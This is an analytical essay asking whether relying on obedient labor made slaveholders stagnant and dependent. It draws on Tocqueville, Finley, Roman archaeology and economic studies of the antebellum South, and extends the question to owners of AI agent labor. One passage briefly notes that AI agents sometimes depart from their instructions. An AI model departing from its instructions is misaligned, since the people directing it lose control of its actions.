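# Could abundant obedient AI labor make its owners stagnant, deskilled and dependent?

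## The claim and the societies it comes from

Since antiquity, writers have argued that slavery harmed slaveholders as well as the people they owned. On this view, a class with obedient workers had little need to invent, manage well, learn a trade or govern competently, and so became worse at all of these. The argument may also apply to the firms and individuals who now hand work to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on instruction. Whether it does depends on whether slavery in fact harmed slaveholders and, if so, exactly how.

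Slave owners wronged the people they held in slavery, and nothing the owners lost changes that. The comparison with AI concerns only how relying on enslaved labor affected the owners, and it does not depend on whether AI systems have moral status.

Benjamin Franklin wrote in the 1750s that slaves harm the families who use them, because the white children grow up "disgusted with labour" and unfit to earn a living (quoted by Jon Elster in the London Review of Books). Adam Smith made an economic version of the claim in 1776. In *Of Systems of Political Economy*, the fourth book of *The Wealth of Nations*, he called slaves "very seldom inventive" and credited all the most important improvements in machinery to free people. He reasoned that a master would take a slave's suggestion as a sign of laziness. His evidence was thin, mostly a remark borrowed from Montesquieu that free miners in Hungary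 used a great deal of machinery while slaves in the neighboring Turkish mines used none, plus some inferences from the price of cloth in Rome.

### Tocqueville's two riverbanks

In *Democracy in America* (1835), the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville made a comparison that was closer to an experiment. The Ohio River separated Kentucky, which allowed slavery, from Ohio, which banned it. Soil and climate were alike on both banks, and Kentucky had a twelve-year head start. Yet the 1830 census counted 937,679 people in Ohio and 688,844 in Kentucky, and Tocqueville described half-empty fields in Kentucky and busy farms in Ohio.

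Tocqueville gave three explanations. First, white people in Kentucky thought work was disgraceful because slaves did it, so they avoided it, and the energetic ones crossed the river to work without shame. Second, slave labor cost more than it appeared to, because the owner paid for each slave's childhood and old age and got slower work in return. Third, slavery changed what the owners wanted. He described the Kentuckian as living in idle independence and caring less for money than for excitement. The Kentuckian put his energy into hunting, military exercises and duels, while his neighbor in Ohio put his into getting rich. Tocqueville concluded that slavery could now "be attacked in the name of the master".

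The economists Bleakley and Rhode (2024) later made the comparison in *The Economic Effects of American Slavery*, using 1860 census figures for the whole border between free and slave states, from Delaware to Missouri. The slave side had almost six enslaved people per thousand acres but forty fewer white people than the free side, so its total population was almost 50 percent lower. Its farmland was also worth less. These gaps remained after they controlled for soil, climate, terrain and river access, and did not appear at state borders where slavery was legal on both sides.

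Wages were about 10 percent higher on the slave side. Cheap land and high wages should have drawn free farmers across the border, but most stayed away. Bleakley and Rhode infer that free people disliked living and working in a slave society enough to give up money to avoid it. This fits Tocqueville's first explanation well and his second poorly. In 2025 slides with the same title, Bleakley and Rhode put the difference in farm productivity between the two sides at under 5 percent in either direction, far too little to explain the gap in land values. Tocqueville's third explanation, about the owners' character, remains an impression. Some of it may be secondhand. The slides reproduce his interview with Timothy Walker, a Cincinnati lawyer who also blamed Kentucky's laziness on slavery and who claimed that Ohio had three times Kentucky's population, when the census showed it had about a third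 more.

Francis (2025), in *Did Slavery Impede the Growth of American Capitalism?*, found that farm values in the slave states fell relative to the national average after abolition, and argues that slavery's practical usefulness offset any harm it did at the border. Bleakley and Rhode accept that land values fell, but point out that the Civil War destroyed a great deal and that changing institutions was itself disruptive. Their reply seems fair, because a fall in prices after 1865 reflects both the end of slavery and the effects of losing a war. Comparing land values across the border before the war avoids this problem.

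### What a slave society is

Many societies have had some slaves, but in a slave society the elite draws much of its income from enslaved workers. The distinction comes mainly from the historian Moses Finley, who counted only five slave societies in history: Greece, Rome, the American South, the Caribbean and Brazil. Finley looked for a high proportion of slaves, an elite that relied on their labor, and a culture that slavery had influenced throughout.

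Historians have attacked both the list and the tests. Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *What is a Slave Society?* (2019) describes the main critique, by Noel Lenski, who adds five societies outside the Western tradition, including Carthage and the West African kingdom of Dahomey. He would also score slave systems on a scale instead of sorting them into two categories. Harper, in *Among slave systems*, agrees that "no clear threshold guards any of these criteria" but thinks the idea is worth saving. Some teachers use a rule of thumb, such as the College Board's suggested slave share of over 20 percent. For a question about what happened to owners, the elite's reliance on slave labor matters more than that share. In *Slavery*, Scheidel (2013) counts Rome as a slave society mostly because its dominant groups needed slave labor to produce their surplus and keep their position.

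The Greek evidence comes largely from Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BC. Finley thought slaves made up about 30 percent of the population, according to a review of his work in The New York Review of Books. Academy 4SC's *Slavery in Classical Athens* gives 15 to 35 percent. Slaves worked in households, workshops and fields, and in the silver mines at Laurion, whose workforce often exceeded ten thousand. Historians disagree about how much of the farming they did. Lenski thinks very little, while Peter Hunt, writing in the same volume, thinks a great deal.

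Rome was a slave society by the third century BC, and large-scale slavery lasted there into the sixth century AD. Scheidel calls it the largest slave society in history, with millions of slaves, though nobody has a reliable figure for their share of the population. Many worked in fields and mines. Others were craftsmen, secretaries, accountants, teachers, physicians and estate managers. Temin (2001), in *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire*, stresses how often Roman owners legally freed their slaves (manumission) and how fully freed people then entered Roman society. The prospect of freedom gave skilled slaves a reason to work well without constant supervision.

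The antebellum South means the slaveholding states of the US in the decades before the Civil War of 1861 to 1865. In 1860 these states held 38 percent of the country's population but only 30 percent of its free population, by Bleakley and Rhode's figures, which implies that roughly three in ten of their people were enslaved. That was just under four million people. Most did farm work, mainly growing cotton, but also tobacco and sugar. Few could expect to be freed, and Temin notes that Southern owners relied mostly on punishment to motivate slaves, where Roman owners relied on hope. The statistics on the South are far better than those on Rome, but a Roman who had slaves keep his accounts, run his estate and teach his children is in some ways closer to a person who delegates office work to AI.

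### Seven separate mechanisms

The statement that slavery harmed the masters bundles together several claims, any of which could be true while the others are false:

- Owners have no reason to save labor, because they already have plenty of it.
- Workers withhold ideas, because they gain nothing from improving the work.
- Owners put their wealth into workers, and less of it goes into land, towns and schools.
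- Owners leave the running of things to others and lose the skill of managing.
- Owners and their children forget how to do the work, or never learn.
- Owners come to depend on workers who may leave, fail or take over.
- Citizens and their institutions lose civic capacity, the ability to deliberate, administer, raise revenue and hold power to account.

Franklin's complaint about idle children belongs to the fifth of these, and Smith's remark about invention belongs to the second. Some of the claims are hard to reconcile. The idea that owners had no reason to save labor depends on slave labor being cheap, but Smith and Tocqueville both thought it was expensive, which would give owners a good reason to buy machines.

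### AI labor in late 2026

An AI agent takes an instruction, breaks it into steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor until it finishes or gets stuck. Agents now write and test software, search and summarize documents, handle customer requests and run analyses, often on jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Physical work lags behind, though Meyerson (2026) describes a humanoid robot hauling a cart in a BMW plant in South Carolina.

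Compliant AI labor means AI agents that work as instructed, without wages or a right to refuse. The word "compliant" simplifies a little, because agents sometimes depart from their instructions. They also turn down some requests because their developers trained them to, and in those cases they are obeying the developers rather than the customer.

Few of the people who use this labor own it. A handful of developers train and control the strongest models, and everyone else pays by subscription or by the amount of use. The developer can raise the price, replace the model or withdraw it. A firm that wants more control can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and run it on its own machines, though it will usually be less capable. Athenian owners also hired out slaves for a fee, but slave ownership was widespread. The South in 1860 had hundreds of thousands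 of slaveholders, and no small group of them could have withdrawn the labor the rest relied on.

Differences in supply and cost matter as much. A slave population grew only through capture, purchase or birth, so owners everywhere bid for the same people. Tocqueville observed that sugar planters in Louisiana earned so much from each slave that they drove up prices in every other slave market. An AI agent can be copied, and the only added expense is the computing power to run the copy. Slave owners also had to support slaves through childhood and old age, while a customer pays for an agent only when there is work to do. Tocqueville described the hiring of free laborers the same way, so in this respect a rented agent is more like the farmhand in Ohio than the slave in Kentucky.

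Slave societies also spent heavily on coercion. In Virginia and the Carolinas, patrols policed the enslaved population, and white men who owned no slaves had to serve in the militia. Developers shape an AI agent's behavior in training, before any customer gives it an order. The training is imperfect and somebody has to check the results, but nobody has to force an agent to start work. The last difference, and the most relevant to the charge of stagnation, is that AI systems do research. They prove theorems, design experiments and help to build their own successors, so an owner who wants a labor-saving invention can now assign them to work on it.

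### Who makes the comparison today

People who compare AI with slavery today are usually worried about displaced workers. Meyerson writes that South Carolina has gone from "slave labor to bot labor", with 161 years in between when employers had to pay people. Meyerson's complaint is about wages, weak unions and a jobless boom, a phrase borrowed from the journalist Greg Ip, in which AI raises profits at most large companies while they cut back on hiring. The owners in this account are doing very well. Meyerson also quotes Aristotle's line about a shuttle that could weave by itself. In the *Politics*, the line is part of an argument that masters would need no slaves if tools did their own work, so the link between automation and slavery is ancient.

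*Slavery and Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion piece by Gorman, a student at Brown University, is also about lost jobs, but it touches on the owners. Gorman argues that planters had no financial reason to industrialize while slavery was so profitable, and that businesses with AI labor will have no reason to diversify. Gorman gives this argument, the first mechanism on the list, only a few lines.

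### The transfer test and the kinds of owner

A resemblance between slave labor and AI labor proves little. The transfer test is to check, for each mechanism, whether the condition that made it work under slavery is also present with AI agents. It can show that what looks like one mechanism is really two. Tocqueville and Smith both described free citizens leaving the ordinary trades, but they gave different causes. Tocqueville blamed shame, since the work made a white man look like a slave. Smith, writing about Athens and Rome, blamed competition, since a poor free man could hardly find customers against the slaves of the rich. The shame seems mostly absent with AI, since few people look down on a programmer for doing what an agent also does, but the competition is plainly present. A mechanism that fails the test may still have a counterpart with AI that works in another way, but the history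 of slavery is no evidence for that counterpart.

The test also needs to specify whose decline is at issue. For this comparison, an owner is whoever benefits from the labor and directs it. A great planter owned the workers, gave the orders (often through an overseer), kept the profit and, in a state government that planters dominated, helped shape the laws. With AI, these roles are divided among several parties. The developer builds the model and controls it. A firm deploys the agents in its business, and an individual user may direct a few of them. Citizens rely on the agents through public services and may or may not share in the income. An accounting firm that hands its audits to agents could forget how to do one within a few years, while the developer that rents out those agents earns fees and keeps its own skills.

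## Cheap labor and invention in Greece and Rome

Greek and Roman engineers built aqueducts, siege engines and water clocks, but neither society had anything like the industrial revolution that began in Britain in the eighteenth century. Historians have long partly blamed slavery. In 1914 the German classicist Hermann Diels argued that there was no such revolution because the aristocracy thought little of technical achievement and slavery left little incentive to look for alternatives to manual labor. *Innovation and Society in the Roman World* (Flohr 2016) traces both ideas through the next fifty years of scholarship. Historians of that period disagreed about the nature of the ancient economy but mostly agreed that its technology had stood still.

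### Finley's case

Moses Finley, who drew up the list of five slave societies, gave the standard version of the argument in a 1965 article. He accepted that the Greeks and Romans had made some technical progress, but thought it never raised productivity by much. Part of his evidence was how ancient states coped when they had too many people to feed. They could send some away, or bring in booty and tribute by conquest. Finley called both stopgaps, and took them as proof that the ancients could not get much more out of each worker. Rome seemed to escape the problem for a while by settling thinly populated land in Spain and Gaul. That option ended in the first century AD, and when barbarian attacks later raised the cost of defense, the western empire could not meet it.

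Finley named two main causes. Cheap labor, much of it enslaved, was easy to get, and the elite did not look for the investments that would pay best. To show the harm done by slavery, in a passage that *Innovation and Economic Progress in the Ancient World* (2015) reprints, he cited a Louisville merchant who told Tocqueville that slavery "deprives us of the energy and spirit of enterprise" found in the free states. Finley warned that ancient slavery operated in a different setting, but he called this comparison "valid and necessary".

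The merchant's remark is weak evidence about cheap labor, because he was talking about what slavery did to the character of white Kentuckians. Finley also needed to show that slaves were so cheap that a machine could not pay for itself, and an opinion from Kentucky in 1831 cannot establish that for Rome.

When Finley restated his view in *The Ancient Economy* (1973), he put more weight on values. He argued that rich landowners lacked the will to pursue growth because they cared more about their standing as citizens and gentlemen than about returns. Concern for status also held back the markets in land, labor and capital, which in turn held back technology and trade. It also helps to explain slavery, because citizens thought it degrading to work for someone else, so the rich could not easily hire them and bought slaves instead. On this account, slavery and technical stagnation both come partly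 from the same values, and freeing the slaves would not have led Roman landowners to invest in machinery.

### Two emperors and two inventors

Two stories about emperors were influential in this debate. In the first, told by the biographer Suetonius, an inventor offered Vespasian, who ruled from AD 69 to 79, a device for moving heavy columns up the Capitoline hill at low cost. Vespasian rewarded him but declined to use it, because he wanted the work to go to people who would otherwise have no income. In the second, a man brought Tiberius unbreakable glass, and Tiberius had him executed, supposedly because the glass would lower the price of gold, silver and copper.

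Finley read the glass story as a sign that the elite was hostile to invention, and he and the historian H. W. Pleket both stressed Vespasian's refusal. Flohr draws the opposite conclusion from the two stories. Both inventors went to the emperor because they expected a reward, and one of them got it. Tiberius killed his visitor because he understood how valuable the invention was. Suetonius recorded Vespasian's decision because it was surprising, which suggests that people normally expected a useful device to be used.

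The Vespasian story has a more basic problem as evidence about slavery, which is that the workers he was protecting were apparently free and poor. An owner had to feed a slave whether or not there were columns to move. The story also makes sense only if the machine was cheaper than the men, which would mean that Roman labor was not always too cheap for machines to compete with.

Flohr's reading has limits too. Stories about emperors include only inventors who approached emperors, so they don't show whether a mill owner or a building contractor would have bought the same device. Either story may also have been embellished. Flohr admits that the written evidence for Roman innovation amounts to little more than a handful of such examples, which is why the debate turned to archaeology.

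### Mills, mines and glass

Kevin Greene published the main rebuttal in 2000, reusing Finley's title, *Technological innovation and economic progress in the ancient world*. According to Flohr, Greene relied mostly on archaeological evidence that Finley did not know about. He proposed that historians stop measuring Greece and Rome against the industrial revolution and see them as the mature phase of Europe's iron age. Iron had become common enough to change everyday work, making farming more productive and large buildings possible.

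The archaeologist Andrew Wilson went further in *Machines, Power and the Ancient Economy* (2002). He concentrated on devices that replaced human power with another source, the kind of technology that cheap slaves should have made pointless. He examined machines for lifting water, water-powered grain mills and the use of water power in mining. He argued that water power was widely used for various purposes by the first century AD, and that it made a real difference to economic performance and the potential for growth per person.

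Grinding grain took a great deal of labor in every ancient community, so the mill is the most informative of the three. According to Wilson's *The uptake of mechanical technology in the ancient world*, the water mill greatly raised each worker's output and created a new trade, the water-miller, separate from the older miller who was also a baker. Some installations were large. According to World History Encyclopedia, an aqueduct built in the early second century AD at Barbegal in southern France could supply sixteen water wheels. In Rome, many mills on the Janiculum hill ground flour with aqueduct water from the third century to the sixth.

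In northwest Spain, Roman gold miners collapsed mountainsides by releasing large volumes of water onto them, then worked through the sediment. The damage is still visible at Las Médulas. At Dolaucothi in Wales, stone anvils bear marks from the trip-hammers that miners used to crush ore. The power source for such machines is harder to identify. At Três Minas in Portugal, about a thousand stone mortars of nearly identical proportions show that the miners had crushing machines, but nothing found there proves that water powered them.

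The Romans used many slaves in mining, but mine owners who could use slave labor still installed machinery. Some of this machinery probably created work for slaves as well as saving it. A device that drained a flooded shaft replaced men bailing with buckets, but it also exposed deeper ore that someone had to dig out.

Flohr adds cheaper and more ordinary goods to the list. Before about 100 BC, craftsmen formed glass in molds, which took skill and a lot of time, so glass vessels were rare. Then somebody, probably in Syria or Judea, discovered how to blow glass into shape through a pipe. By the middle of the first century AD, glassblowers worked across the Roman world, and a few decades later ordinary households in Pompeii owned their products. The encyclopedist Pliny the Elder wrote in the 70s AD that the screw that made winepresses easier to work was less than a century old, and that a smaller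 and more powerful press had followed it. Concrete and standardized bricks and blocks reduced the labor and skill needed to build a wall.

Pompeii is a good place to test the idea that slavery and new technology are incompatible, because it had plenty of both. Bernard (2025), in *Slavery, Prosperity, and Inequality in Roman Pompeii*, estimates that the town's slaveholders made about 6 million sesterces a year by exploiting their slaves, probably the largest single source of income in its urban economy. The town also had cheap blown glass, and a painting in one of its cloth-finishing workshops shows a screw press. Flohr dates the main period of Roman innovation from the second century BC until well into the second century AD, when Rome was already a large-scale slave society.

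Textiles fit Finley's view better. Clothmaking was one of the biggest Roman industries, and Flohr finds that the most time-consuming steps hardly changed until late antiquity. A new type of loom seems to have appeared in the first century AD without much effect on output. Cheap labor could explain this, but so could technical difficulty, since free societies also took a very long time to mechanize spinning.

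### Whether slave labor was cheap

Finley's argument about costs assumes that slaves were cheap, and economists have since tried to check this. Temin argues that slaves in the early Roman Empire belonged to the same labor market as free workers. He says such a market exists when enough workers can change jobs or move, and their pay roughly matches what they produce. He thinks free workers met both conditions. Skilled people earned more than unskilled ones, no guild or hereditary rule tied workers to a trade, and the spread of wages looks like that of preindustrial Europe. Slaves joined this market because the hope of manumission made many of them act like free workers.

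If Temin is right, slave labor was probably no great bargain. Buyers who knew what a slave could produce would have bid up the price until little of the advantage was left. The estimates he uses also imply that slaves were a minority of the workforce. In those estimates, one-third of Italy's roughly six million people were enslaved, and perhaps one-half in the city of Rome. Surviving census returns from Egypt suggest that about 10 percent of people there were enslaved, mostly women who seem to have worked in households. Many potential buyers of machinery were therefore employing free people.

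Free workers were cheap too. Temin points out that almost all workers before the industrial revolution lived close to subsistence, because higher output led to a larger population instead of higher pay. A Roman estate owner with no slaves could therefore still have hired workers for little more than their keep, which weakens the argument that slavery in particular held back invention.

Temin's case is strongest for educated slaves in cities. He concedes that unskilled rural slaves may have lived under something like American slavery. These are the workers a mill or a harvesting machine would have replaced. His wage evidence is sparse, and he calls the population figures highly uncertain.

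Slave prices give a more direct check. Scheidel's *Real Slave Prices and the Relative Cost of Slave Labor* (2005) compares them with daily wages and grain prices. By this measure, slaves were cheap in classical Athens and expensive in Roman Egypt and other parts of the empire under the early emperors. Prices in Italy under the Republic, before 27 BC, are very poorly known but were probably low.

But labor can be expensive even when slaves are cheap to buy. Guthmann's *La economía de la esclavitud grecorromana* describes a model that he and Scheidel published in 2025 to explain the gap between Athens and Egypt. In the model, owners have to pay for supervision, which gets more expensive as slaves become a larger part of the population. Free supervisors run short, so owners appoint slaves as foremen and have to offer them bonuses, a share of the profits or the promise of freedom. Each additional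 slave then brings in less, so buyers pay less for one.

| | Athens, fourth century BC | Roman Egypt, first and second centuries AD |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an unskilled adult slave | 180 to 250 drachmas | 900 to 1,400 drachmas |
| Price in days of unskilled wages | about 150 to 200 | about 1,000 |
| Expected yearly return on the price | 12 to 16 percent | about 10 percent |
| Slaves as a share of the workforce | at least half | under 10 percent |

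The owner's yearly profit is the slave's price multiplied by the rate of return. For each unskilled slave, it was between 18 and 32 days' wages in Athens and about 100 in Egypt. So an Athenian who bought a slave for half a year's pay gained roughly a month's pay each year, after allowing for deaths, escapes and manumissions. The slave was a good investment, but the labor was far from costless. These numbers are rough. Guthmann's slave share for Athens is at the high end of what historians propose, and because he and Scheidel fitted the model to these two societies, the fact that it reproduces them is only a modest test.

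The price pattern also suggests a better version of Finley's argument. Slavery expanded in classical Greece and Republican Italy when free labor was expensive and captives were cheap. According to the theory of induced innovation, a costly input prompts inventions that save on it. High wages should therefore have encouraged labor-saving inventions, but imported slaves may have reduced that incentive. The theory would also predict more interest in machines under the early emperors, when slaves cost more, and Wilson finds water power in wide use in that period. But the mills are hard to date, few prices survive, and peace and larger markets could have had the same effect.

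### What the ancient record can support

How inventive Rome looks depends a good deal on the comparison. It falls short of Victorian Britain, but so did every other society before Britain. *Why no Roman Industrial Revolution?*, from The Roots of Progress, reports the historian Bret Devereaux's argument that Britain industrialized by a very particular route, through coal mines that needed pumping, steam engines to pump them and a textile industry ready to use the power. Rome had none of this in place. If so, we don't need owners' lack of interest in saving labor to explain why Rome had no steam age.

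Other preindustrial societies make a fairer comparison. In 2020 the historian Taco Terpstra compared Roman technological progress with that of medieval Europe and imperial China, which both later produced inventions the Romans lacked. Medieval Europeans had windmills, mechanical clocks and spectacles, and the Chinese had printing, gunpowder and the magnetic compass. Medieval Europe depended much less on slaves than Roman Italy had, which fits Finley's view. But imperial China also relied mainly on free or tenant farmers, and it did not industrialize before Britain. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of slavery, because the three societies differed in many other ways, including how many rival states they contained and what earlier inventions they had inherited.

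Scheidel has resisted the more optimistic view of Rome. Flohr reports that he thinks the Romans mostly adopted and spread technology from the Greek-speaking East, which was not enough to keep income per person rising. His *Approaching the Roman Economy* explains why the usual measures of growth are unreliable. Water mills rarely leave remains, so the number of known sites may reflect survival more than use. Shipwrecks are only visible if they carried durable cargo, so a switch from clay jars to barrels or sacks would look like a collapse in trade.

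The finds rule out the strong claim that owners with plenty of slaves will not adopt labor-saving machines, since Roman owners adopted several. The weaker claim, that they would have adopted more if labor had been harder to get, may well be true. Testing it would require two similar regions that differed in slavery, like the two banks of the Ohio River that Tocqueville compared, and good records of output and machinery in both. Historians of the ancient world have no such comparison. The spread of mills is also better evidence about adoption than about invention, because a society can install many water wheels while inventing very little.

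### Contempt for manual work

The Italian historian Aldo Schiavone makes a cultural argument that does not depend on the price of slaves. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* reproduces a discussion of it by the economist Mark Koyama. Schiavone accepts that Rome was rich, and estimates that Europe's total wealth did not far exceed Rome's until at least the time of Philip II of Spain, in the sixteenth century. But he thinks Rome had no prospect of sustained growth.

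He argues that slaves did so much of the work in manufacturing that free people came to see such work as degrading, as in Tocqueville's Kentucky. Educated people avoided it, along with the practical mechanics it involved. So the engineers who built bridges, aqueducts and war machines never saw that machines would be most useful on farms and in workshops. Successful merchants did not change this, because they wanted to leave trade. Cicero, the statesman and writer, respected trade most when the trader had made his fortune and retired to a country estate.

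Schiavone's argument goes too far as a description of farming. After Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, the Senate ordered a Latin translation of a Carthaginian treatise on agriculture. Senators wrote farming manuals of their own, and Pliny recorded improvements to winepresses and the inventors of many everyday techniques. Cicero called agriculture the occupation most worthy of a free man, which helps to explain the exception. The argument works better for workshops, where the work carried no such honor. But glassblowing and new pottery kilns came out of workshops too, apparently without much help from the learned. Rihll (2021), in *Slavery and Technology in Pre-Industrial Contexts*, adds that skilled slaves who hoped for freedom had their own reasons to improve their work. Contempt for manual work could still have prevented a regular exchange between mathematicians and craftsmen, which mattered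 a great deal in Europe after 1600.

It is also unclear how much of the contempt came from slavery. Cicero compared working for wages to servitude, so he partly despised taking orders from an employer, whatever the job. French nobles and Chinese scholar-officials also looked down on manual work, though their societies had few slaves. Slavery probably strengthened an attitude that landed elites tend to have anyway. Koyama finds the argument powerful but says nobody can yet assess it decisively.

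### Contempt for work done by AI agents

Schiavone's mechanism depends on a despised class of workers, whom a free person would resemble by doing the same job, and on a more honorable life that educated people can withdraw to. AI agents are not a social class, so doing the same work as them mostly doesn't carry the shame Tocqueville described. Computers overtook the best chess players in the 1990s, but people still admire grandmasters. If anything, many readers think less of a text when they learn that a machine wrote it, which raises the standing of writing done by people.

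In Rome, where slaves also did educated work, writing kept its prestige even though the playwright Terence had been a slave and Cicero dictated to an enslaved secretary, Tiro. Medicine had less prestige. Many physicians in Rome were slaves or freedmen, and few upper-class Romans took up the profession. One likely reason for the difference is that senators still competed for fame by writing speeches and histories under their own names, but had nothing to gain from practicing medicine.

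By that reasoning, science and literature are fairly safe where people still earn a reputation from them. A mathematician who wants to be known for a theorem will not think proofs are beneath her just because an agent can also write them. Routine work lacks that protection, and a manager at a firm that deploys agents may well look down on an analyst who spends a day cleaning data that an agent could clean in minutes. The manager would be objecting to wasted time, and that view could reverse if the agents became expensive or made serious mistakes. The Roman attitude was about rank, so a change in prices would not have removed it so easily.

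The effect inside the firm could still resemble what Schiavone describes, with senior people designing products and setting strategy without ever looking at the raw data. Developers are less at risk of this, as long as the employees they most admire work directly on the models. The effect on invention would also differ, because Roman craftsmen seldom had access to the mathematics that educated Romans kept to themselves, while an agent that cleans a laboratory's data can also know the relevant theory and propose the next experiment.

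## When cheap labor discourages new machines

The Roman finds cannot show whether owners would have bought more machines if workers had been harder to get. The United States offers better evidence because its slave and free states shared a patent system and left census and wage records that economists can compare. Some comparisons suggest that cheap labor held back machinery. But Southern slaveholders quickly adopted new technology that made each worker more productive, so the effect of cheap labor depends on the kind of technology.

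### Why expensive labor can prompt invention

The economist John Hicks set out the theory of induced innovation in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), where he called a change in the relative prices of inputs "itself a spur to invention". In 1962 the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk used the idea to explain why nineteenth-century American manufacturers mechanized faster than British ones. Workers were scarcer in America, so a machine that replaced them saved more money. Robert Allen later made a similar argument about the spinning jenny, which spread quickly in Britain and slowly in France and India, where wages were lower.

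Suppose a machine costs 200 a year and replaces 100 days of labor. At a daily wage of 3, it saves 300 in wages, so the owner gains 100. At a wage of 1, it saves only 100, so the owner loses 100. The machine breaks even at a wage of 2.

Labor costs in the antebellum US may have been about that far apart. Mao and Wang (2018), in *Access to Finance and Technological Innovation*, put the average northern farm wage at 43.8 cents a day and the average price of hiring a slave in the South at 14.5 cents. A planter who owned his workers faced much the same choice as one who hired them, because he could hire out anyone a machine replaced. But the real gap may have been smaller. Mao and Wang also cite the historian Robert Starobin, who thought hired slaves were only 25 to 40 percent cheaper than free laborers. If the free wage is 3, a slave's day would cost between 1.80 and 2.25, so a machine that breaks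 even at 2 might or might not save money.

Hicks's reasoning also leaves out two effects of scarce labor: there are fewer workers to use a new technology, and high wages reduce the profits that would pay for it. In most economic growth models, these effects outweigh the one Hicks described, and scarce labor slows technological progress. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, worked out the conditions under which scarce labor speeds or slows that progress.

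In his main model, output G depends on the amount of labor L, other inputs Z such as land, and the level of technology θ. Developing technology to that level costs C(θ). The firm that develops the technology and sells it to producers chooses θ to make G(L, Z, θ) − C(θ) as large as possible. The result depends on how better technology changes labor's marginal product, which is the amount that one more worker adds to output:

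- If ∂²G/∂L∂θ < 0, better technology lowers labor's marginal product. It is labor-saving, and scarce labor encourages it.
- If ∂²G/∂L∂θ > 0, better technology raises labor's marginal product. It is labor-complementary, and scarce labor discourages it.

A developer keeps improving a technology until the next improvement would cost as much as it brings in. A shortage of workers makes it worthwhile to improve a reaping machine further, because the machine is worth more when there are few people to bring in the harvest. The same shortage discourages improvements to hand tools, which are worth more when there are many people to use them.

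A better seed can work like the hand tool. Suppose it costs an estate 200 a year to obtain and test, and adds 30 a year to what each worker produces. An estate with ten workers produces 300 more and should switch, but one with five produces only 150 more and should keep the old seed.

Acemoglu's model also implies that owners do not necessarily lose by choosing cheap labor over machines. If every firm picks its own technology in a competitive market and no firm learns from another, a British manufacturer who turned down an American machine was right to do so, because at British wages the machine would have cost more than it saved. By the same logic, a planter who turned down a machine because slaves were cheaper was no poorer for it. Scarce labor leads to real technological advances only if firms would otherwise invest too little in technology. That can happen because other firms benefit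 from what one firm learns, or because the seller of a new machine collects only part of the benefit. In that case, much of the loss from cheap labor falls on other firms and on later inventors, who have less to build on.

Acemoglu thinks the new machines of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries may well have been labor-saving, as Habakkuk and Allen supposed. He is less sure about modern technology, because wages have long risen along with it. He also shows that scarce labor can speed up technological progress in one industry and slow it in another, so the effect need not be the same across an economy.

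### Banks and patents

Mao and Wang tested the theory with a change in banking law. In the early nineteenth century, opening a bank usually required a charter from the state legislature, and existing banks lobbied to keep competitors out. Between 1837 and 1860, 18 states passed "free banking" laws that let anyone with enough capital open a bank. The timing of these laws seems to have had little to do with invention. In New York, the law followed a kidnapping scandal that implicated prominent Freemasons and weakened the political faction that had limited charters.

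New banks could help inventors directly. A free bank in Watertown, New York, lent to a partnership that made portable steam engines and grew to employ 150 machinists. To measure the general effect, Mao and Wang compared the change in patents after each free banking law with the change in states that had no such law at the time. By the third year, free banking had added 11.1 patents a year to a state's total, compared with an average of about 25. In a later draft, Mao and Wang (2021) put the gain at 12.1.

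If expensive labor encourages labor-saving machines, easier credit should have increased patents most where employers had the most to gain from replacing workers. As expected, the increase came almost entirely from the free states. In the slave states, total patents barely changed, and farm patents fell. Mao and Wang write in their 2018 introduction that manufacturing patents rose in the slave states, but their estimates show a rise only relative to farm patents. Adding that relative rise to the fall in farm patents gives a change in manufacturing patents of about zero.

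The 2021 draft compares states by the share of their population that was enslaved early in the century, instead of sorting them into two groups. Where the share was 4.4 percent, farm patents were 87 percent higher three years after a free banking law than they would have been without it. Where the share was 30.4 percent, they were about 3 percent lower.

Mao and Wang attribute the difference to what the banks financed. In the free states, banks lent to merchants and manufacturers, who competed with farmers for workers and drove up wages. In states with many slaves, banks helped planters buy more slaves and accepted slaves as collateral. The enslaved share of the population grew, the cost of farm labor fell, and farmers had less reason to want machines. For example, inventors in New York, Pennsylvania and Ohio patented a series of devices for separating grain from chaff, while slaves on Southern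 plantations did this work with baskets.

A cholera outbreak between 1849 and 1854 provides another check, because it killed many enslaved people in some counties and few in others. New banks increased invention more in counties where more enslaved people had died, and less in places that had received many Irish immigrants, who often took hard jobs at very low pay. The published article, *Access to Finance and Technological Innovation* (2022), bases its claim that exploited labor caused the difference on these two tests.

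The Southern part of this evidence is thin. Only five slave states passed free banking laws, and within three years Georgia and Alabama had gained one free bank each and Florida none. Most of the new Southern banks opened in Tennessee. Mao and Wang get similar results when they count the banks in each county, which gives the finding some support. But slave states averaged fewer than one farm patent a year, so a tiny change in the number is a large percentage change.

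### A flood and a change of law

The South after abolition provides two more tests, because employers no longer owned their workers but could still keep many workers' pay low. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) studies the lower Mississippi in the 1920s, where white planters depended on low-paid Black laborers and sharecroppers. Tractors could already plant and cultivate cotton with about 30 percent less labor than mules and horses, but plantations hardly used them. This may have been partly because planters still needed many people to pick cotton in the fall. They therefore hired workers by the year, and a tractor in the spring would only have replaced people they had already hired.

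In 1927 the Mississippi River broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. In Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas, 45 percent of the Black population of the flooded areas went into Red Cross camps, which powerful local planters in effect controlled. In many camps, guards forced Black men to work on the levees or on planters' farms, and beat those who tried to leave. Many displaced families moved on to Chicago or other Northern cities.

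Hornbeck and Naidu used census data from 1900 to 1970 to compare flooded counties with unflooded ones in the same state that had looked similar before the 1927 flood. The flooded counties lost Black residents immediately and did not regain them. Over the following decades, their farms became larger and used more machinery and other capital than farms in the unflooded counties. A trade journal reported in November 1927 that farm-machinery salesmen were busy in districts that most families had left. In 1931, Mississippi's agricultural extension service published a comparison of five plantations worked by tenants and five worked with tractors.

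Hornbeck and Naidu think the flood's other possible effects on farming, such as destroying old equipment or altering the soil, explain the results less well. They also found little of the same change in counties along other large Southern rivers that had not flooded.

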